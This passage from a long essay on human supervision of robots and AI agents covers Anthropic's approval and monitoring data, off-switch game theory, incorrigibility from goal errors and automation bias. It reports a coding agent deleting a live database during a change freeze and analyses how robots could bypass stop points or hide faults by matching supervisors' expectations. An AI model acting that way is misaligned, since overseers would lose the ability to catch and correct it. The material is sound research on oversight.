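Many of the interruptions were not stops in the sense used here. Anthropic used its own model to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction; in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7%, the user had already received enough help. The categories don't show how many interruptions were necessary.

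Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits the calculation at the start of the section, in which a lower chance of failure makes other work more attractive than watching. It is unclear how much of the fall came from trust and how much from having less to correct.

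Anthropic's agent helps decide when a person is needed. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. A supervisor can watch a robot less if it reliably asks when it is unsure, but Anthropic cautions that its agent may not be asking at the right moments.

### How much an approval catches

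A supervisor may look at every action without judging each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of requests for permission to carry out an action, but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented.

Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the 97% figure does not by itself prove carelessness. An experiment in the same post gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

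The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so people may do better on real projects. Even so, a supervisor who catches 13.6% of faults falls far short of the perfect judgement assumed in the first calculation, and of the 40% at which watching becomes worthwhile under the 2023 study's payoffs. She would not be an effective deterrent either, because to keep the delivery robot to two trips she would have to inspect every plan and catch the tray at least 43% of the time.

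The difference between 3% and 39% suggests that people give more thought to one plan than to a long series of small steps. That supports having supervisors inspect plans rather than approve individual actions, although users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design.

Anthropic uses a program to do the routine monitoring. The program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, and its performance did not decline over a session. When it blocks a command, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job, so a stop doesn't have to end the task the way it does for the coffee robot. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

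Anthropic sells the agent and published these results to justify making the automatic check the default, so the results need independent confirmation. The post also omits how often the check blocks harmless commands, the most important figure for measuring unneeded stops. Readers can't infer it from the share of dangerous commands caught, because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

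Neither report measures whether the agent behaves differently when nobody is watching. Until someone does, the mistakes a person can catch justify supervising it, but deterrence does not. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This agrees with the first calculation, in which a more serious failure justifies watching even when it is less likely, provided the person watching can recognise the fault.

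## When stopping what one does not understand is right

A supervisor can seldom inspect a robot's sensors or map, so behaviour she can't explain may be the only sign of a fault she sees. Most planning results so far assume the robot's model is correct, in which case stopping a surprising plan never prevents a failure. If the model can be wrong, some of those stops prevent failures, but she can't know which ones when she makes them.

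### When two maps disagree

In the coffee example, the two maps disagree about the short route, so one of them is wrong. Suppose the robot's map is wrong about 2% of passages and hers about 5%, the errors are unrelated, and half of all passages are open. Out of 10,000 passages, 340 would appear open only on the robot's map. The robot would be right for 245 of them and wrong for 95.

If she sees the robot head for one of these passages, the chance that it will fail is 95/340, or 28%. Under the payoffs of the 2023 user study, she should stop it whenever that chance is above 1/6, so she should stop this robot, even though its map is much better than hers and most of the stops will be unnecessary. Letting it continue would be the better choice only if its map were wrong less than about a fifth as often as hers.

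A robot that is right 98% of the time can be much less reliable when it surprises someone, because most of its correct decisions come from cases where the maps agree.

### The off-switch game

A stop works only if the robot allows it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse when a robot would have a reason to. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what she wants. It has an action in mind and three choices:

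- It can act at once, bypassing her.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that she can either approve it or switch the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose she approves an action only if it is good for her. Waiting is then never worse than the other two choices, because the good actions go ahead and she stops the bad ones. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good.

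This depends on her choice being informative. If she pressed the switch at random, a stop would be no evidence that the action was bad, and waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and a toddler would not recognise a fault.

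When the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution, the benefit of waiting over the better of the other choices is

σ² × r − |μ| × c.

μ is the value the robot expects the action to have, and σ² is the variance, a measure of the robot's uncertainty. r is the average rate at which her probability of approving rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has no reason to wait if it is certain (σ² = 0) and she might overrule it, or if her decisions do not depend on the action's value (r = 0).

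A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In one set of simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified waited more readily but was less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### How many unneeded stops are too many

As a simpler example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

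0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average.

If the robot waits, and the person stops every bad action but also a share f of the good ones, the average is

0.8 × 10 × (1 − f) = 8(1 − f).

Waiting is better only while f is below 0.25. If she also misses some of the bad actions, the limit is lower still.

| Share of good actions she stops | Value of waiting if she catches every bad action | Value of waiting if she misses half of them |
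|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.10 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 3 |

A robot has more reason to leave the decision to a person who makes fewer unneeded stops. The coffee supervisor stops every attempt at the short route that she sees, so her stops don't show whether the passage is open. If the robot corrects her map, her next stop will be better evidence of a real problem.

The case for waiting is also stronger when bad actions do more harm. If a bad action lost 30 points instead of 10, acting at once would be worth only 2 points, and waiting would be better as long as she stopped fewer than three-quarters of the good actions.

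When the robot is already confident, the benefit of waiting can be very small. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel that its user is 90% likely to want. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth points out that the assistant might mishear the answer. With these figures, it would do better not to ask if it mistook yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time. He also notes that an agent designed to give extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it.

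Other researchers have relaxed the original assumptions about the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that if the person makes mistakes, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants.

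### When the robot misjudges its own odds

The +10 and −10 example assumes that the robot knows the odds. An overconfident robot is less willing to wait for correction, even though it needs correction more. Suppose it believes the action is good with probability 0.95, when the real figure is 0.8. It then expects 9 from acting at once and 9.5(1 − f) from waiting, where f is the share of good actions the person stops, so it will wait only if f is below about 5%. If she stops 15% of good actions, the robot acts at once and gets 6 on average, instead of the 6.8 it would have got by waiting.

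A fault in the robot's goal can be worse. The off-switch game belongs to a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot learns what a person wants from her actions. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if the program that interprets her wishes contains a mistake.

In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which, and the robot can infer it from her orders. But 1 robot in 10 has a sign error, so it values the −50 outcome at +54 and takes the risky action whatever she orders. This loses 50 points in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 points any robot can earn at most. An off switch that the robot is free to ignore makes no difference, because the faulty robot understands the order to stop but still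 calculates that it should carry on.

A switch that the robot cannot override helps. The person orders the safe action, which a working robot carries out for 1 point. If the robot starts the risky action instead, she shuts it down for 0 points. The average is then 0.9 points. But this works only if the robot has to pass through a point where she can stop it, and a faulty robot will bypass that point if it can find a way.

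Carey also considers rewarding the robot for accepting a shutdown. If the reward is large, even robots that work properly shut themselves down and achieve nothing. If it only makes up for what the robot expects to lose, the robot may still avoid shutdown when doing so brings even a small benefit. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the program is wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible but does not design one.

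In the studies of robot supervisors, the robot cannot override the stop button. The coffee robot can still plan around the button by choosing a route on which the supervisor won't want to press it.

### When obedience is the safer choice

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a person who sometimes gives a robot the wrong order. The robot can obey every order, or it can infer what she wants from her orders so far and do what seems best. They prove that, if its model of her is correct, a robot that infers what she wants does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if she makes mistakes. All of its advantage comes from the orders it disobeys. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

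The more mistakes a human supervisor makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement. But her mistakes also make her wishes harder to infer, so the robot takes longer to achieve that gain.

Obedience can be better when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. If a delivery robot's model leaves out spills, for example, an order to carry coffee and parcels separately looks like a mistake. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that chose among 10 actions, whose value to the person depended on 10 features. Robots whose models were missing some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include too much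 in the robot's model rather than too little.

They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds and, after each order, infers the preferences that would best explain it. If its model is good enough, acting on those preferences should nearly always lead to the action the supervisor ordered. If they often lead to a different action, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The robot can therefore treat an order it doesn't understand as evidence about its model, much as the supervisor can treat a baffling turn as evidence.

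Carey gives a case the test would miss. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a similar bad one. The person always orders the good one, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test. Once it is free to decide for itself, it carries out the bad one every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore every order to shut down.

### When each side lacks a fact

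In the original off-switch game, the person knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, which brings the game much closer to the problem of two maps. In the paper's example, a software assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four possible combinations of versions are equally likely.

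| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. With version 1, running the code is worth −1 to her on average, so she stops it. With version 2, it is worth +2, so she lets it run. The average over all four cases is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and waits for the supervisor only when the code is new. She then no longer stops old code unnecessarily on version 1, and the average rises to 7/4. She makes the best decision she can in both arrangements, but always deferring to her is a mistake because she lacks a fact.

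If the assistant told her which code it had, she would run only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2, which is better than taking the decision away from her. This supports explaining a plan to a supervisor where possible. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. Partial improvements in information are less reliable. In some of their examples, when the person has more information, the assistant's best policy is to defer to her less often.

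Their proofs also assume that both sides understand the game correctly. A robot with a faulty map may be confident of something false, which is different from just lacking a fact.

### Faults that look normal

The opposite error to an unneeded stop is to let a faulty plan run because it looks right. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected a broken bracket, so the stack will probably fall. The operator can't see this, and thinks there is a 30% chance of some such hazard. The job is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, so to her it is worth

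0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

She would let the robot go ahead even if it asked her to decide. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls. She would step in if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%, but nothing about the proposal looks odd enough to raise her estimate. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it whenever it asked. The robot in this model can only go ahead or ask; it cannot refuse the job.

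Explicable planning can create the same problem. McPherson and colleagues proved that stops can become reliable evidence of faults, but their proof assumes that a faulty vehicle can't behave as expected, because it doesn't turn to avoid an obstacle it hasn't detected. A robot that plans a whole delivery to match its supervisor's expectations can still match them when its map is wrong or its cargo is leaking. Matching expectations then prevents necessary stops as well as unnecessary ones.

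In a silent failure, an automated car misses a hazard and gives no warning, which tests whether the driver can notice the fault unaided. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers through six such failures each in a simulator. Three of the six hazards were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. Clues to these hazards came into view about 50–70 metres away. At 50 km/h, for example, a driver would have 3.6–5 seconds to notice the clue, realise that the car had not reacted, and take over.

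Each driver saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, the car's planned path, both, or neither. When the car failed, the display made the fault visible because a box was missing or the path ran through the hazard. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, while the planned path increased their trust most. The information that makes people trust a car may therefore not be what best helps them catch its mistakes. However, there were only 48 drivers, so an even split across the four conditions would leave 12 in each.

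Wang, He and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on silent failures. In one, drivers who were busy with another task reacted more slowly and left their lane more often. In another, drivers braked later than when driving manually.

People can also stop checking a system because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system does without enough scrutiny. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when people took part in each step and when the agent worked alone. In some incidents with more independent agents, supervision had lapsed while the system still seemed to be working as expected. In one 2025 case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database during a ban on changes, and the founder found out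 only afterwards.

These incidents can't show how common automation bias is, because the researchers excluded cases in which the agent caused no failure or harm. That would usually leave out cases in which a supervisor stopped the agent in time.

In the test with planted commands in Anthropic's coding agent, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, though this rate is for one kind of task. If the person in the +10 and −10 example caught the same share of bad actions, waiting for her would be worthwhile only if she stopped fewer than 3.4% of the good ones.

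### Counting both errors

People may intervene less often because a robot has become easier to understand, because its faults have become harder to see, or because they have stopped looking. An earlier example shows how different these are. Left alone, a robot would fail 100 of 2,000 tasks and complete the other 1,900. It makes a baffling turn in 60 of the tasks it would fail and 380 of those it would complete. Suppose the supervisor watches every task and stops the robot at every baffling turn.

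Suppose the robot starts conforming to her expectations, so that baffling turns disappear from the tasks it would complete. If it can still conform despite most faults, perhaps only 10 of the 100 failures still include such a turn, but if faults prevent it from conforming, all 60 failures that included one still do. The last two columns of the table show the points lost compared with perfect judgement, first under the payoffs of the 2023 user study, where each failure lost 200 points, and then with a loss of 2,000 points per failure.

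| Situation | All stops | Unneeded stops | Missed faults | Points lost | Points lost, serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot ignores her expectations | 440 | 380 | 40 | 29,000 | 101,000 |
| Robot conforms, most faults hidden | 10 | 0 | 90 | 22,500 | 184,500 |
| Robot conforms, faults still show | 60 | 0 | 40 | 10,000 | 82,000 |
| Supervisor never stops it | 0 | 0 | 100 | 25,000 | 205,000 |

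A designer who only counted stops would rank the supervisor who does nothing first and the robot that hides most of its faults second. That robot does better than the original when failures are minor, but it nearly doubles the losses when they are serious. The table leaves out the extra losses from the longer plans.

Researchers therefore need to report both the share of sound plans that people stop and the share of faulty plans that they let through. People could easily reduce the first to zero by stopping nothing, or the second by stopping everything. With the original robot, people stop 20% of sound plans and let through 40% of faulty ones. With the robot that hides its faults, the figures are 0% and 90%.

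An experiment has to include faults to measure whether supervisors miss them. The arm in the table-clearing study by Chen and colleagues always succeeded, so every drop in interventions counted as an improvement. The same people might have been just as willing to let a faulty arm take the glass, and the study could not have detected this. McPherson and colleagues' vehicles did miss some obstacles, so their design is a better model for future studies.

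### Penalising failures that nobody sees

Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues recognise that their trust-aware robot should not always seek complete trust. A supervisor who never watches loses nothing if the robot's model is correct. For cases where the model might be wrong, they propose that the robot allow for a small chance of failing while nobody is watching, with a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust if it does. They compare this to the off-switch game, where uncertainty gives the robot a reason to accept oversight, and suggest it could help avoid automation bias.

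The coffee example gives an idea of how large the penalty has to be. At the highest trust level, the supervisor watches 23.3% of deliveries, and the short route has an expected cost of 9.96. Suppose an unwatched attempt at it fails with probability ε, at a penalty of F, and that the long route carries no such risk. The short route then costs

9.96 + 0.767 × ε × F.

The 12-step long route is the better choice when the chance of failure times the penalty for failure (ε × F) is above about 2.66 steps. If the chance of failure is 1%, the penalty has to be more than about 266 steps. Above that threshold, the robot takes the long route at every trust level, so it gains nothing from being trusted completely.

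Zahedi and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and their model would need another change to make it work well. In the model, trust rises whenever the robot follows the expected plan, so the robot could lower the supervisor's trust to keep her watching only by surprising her. That is close to the staged failures described earlier as manipulation. It would be better to let the robot ask her to watch a particular task.

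The penalty also depends on ε, the robot's estimate of its own chance of failure. A robot with a wrong map may well overestimate how reliable the map is, and so set ε too low. The designer should therefore set ε from tests of how often the robot fails, including tests in which its behaviour looked normal.
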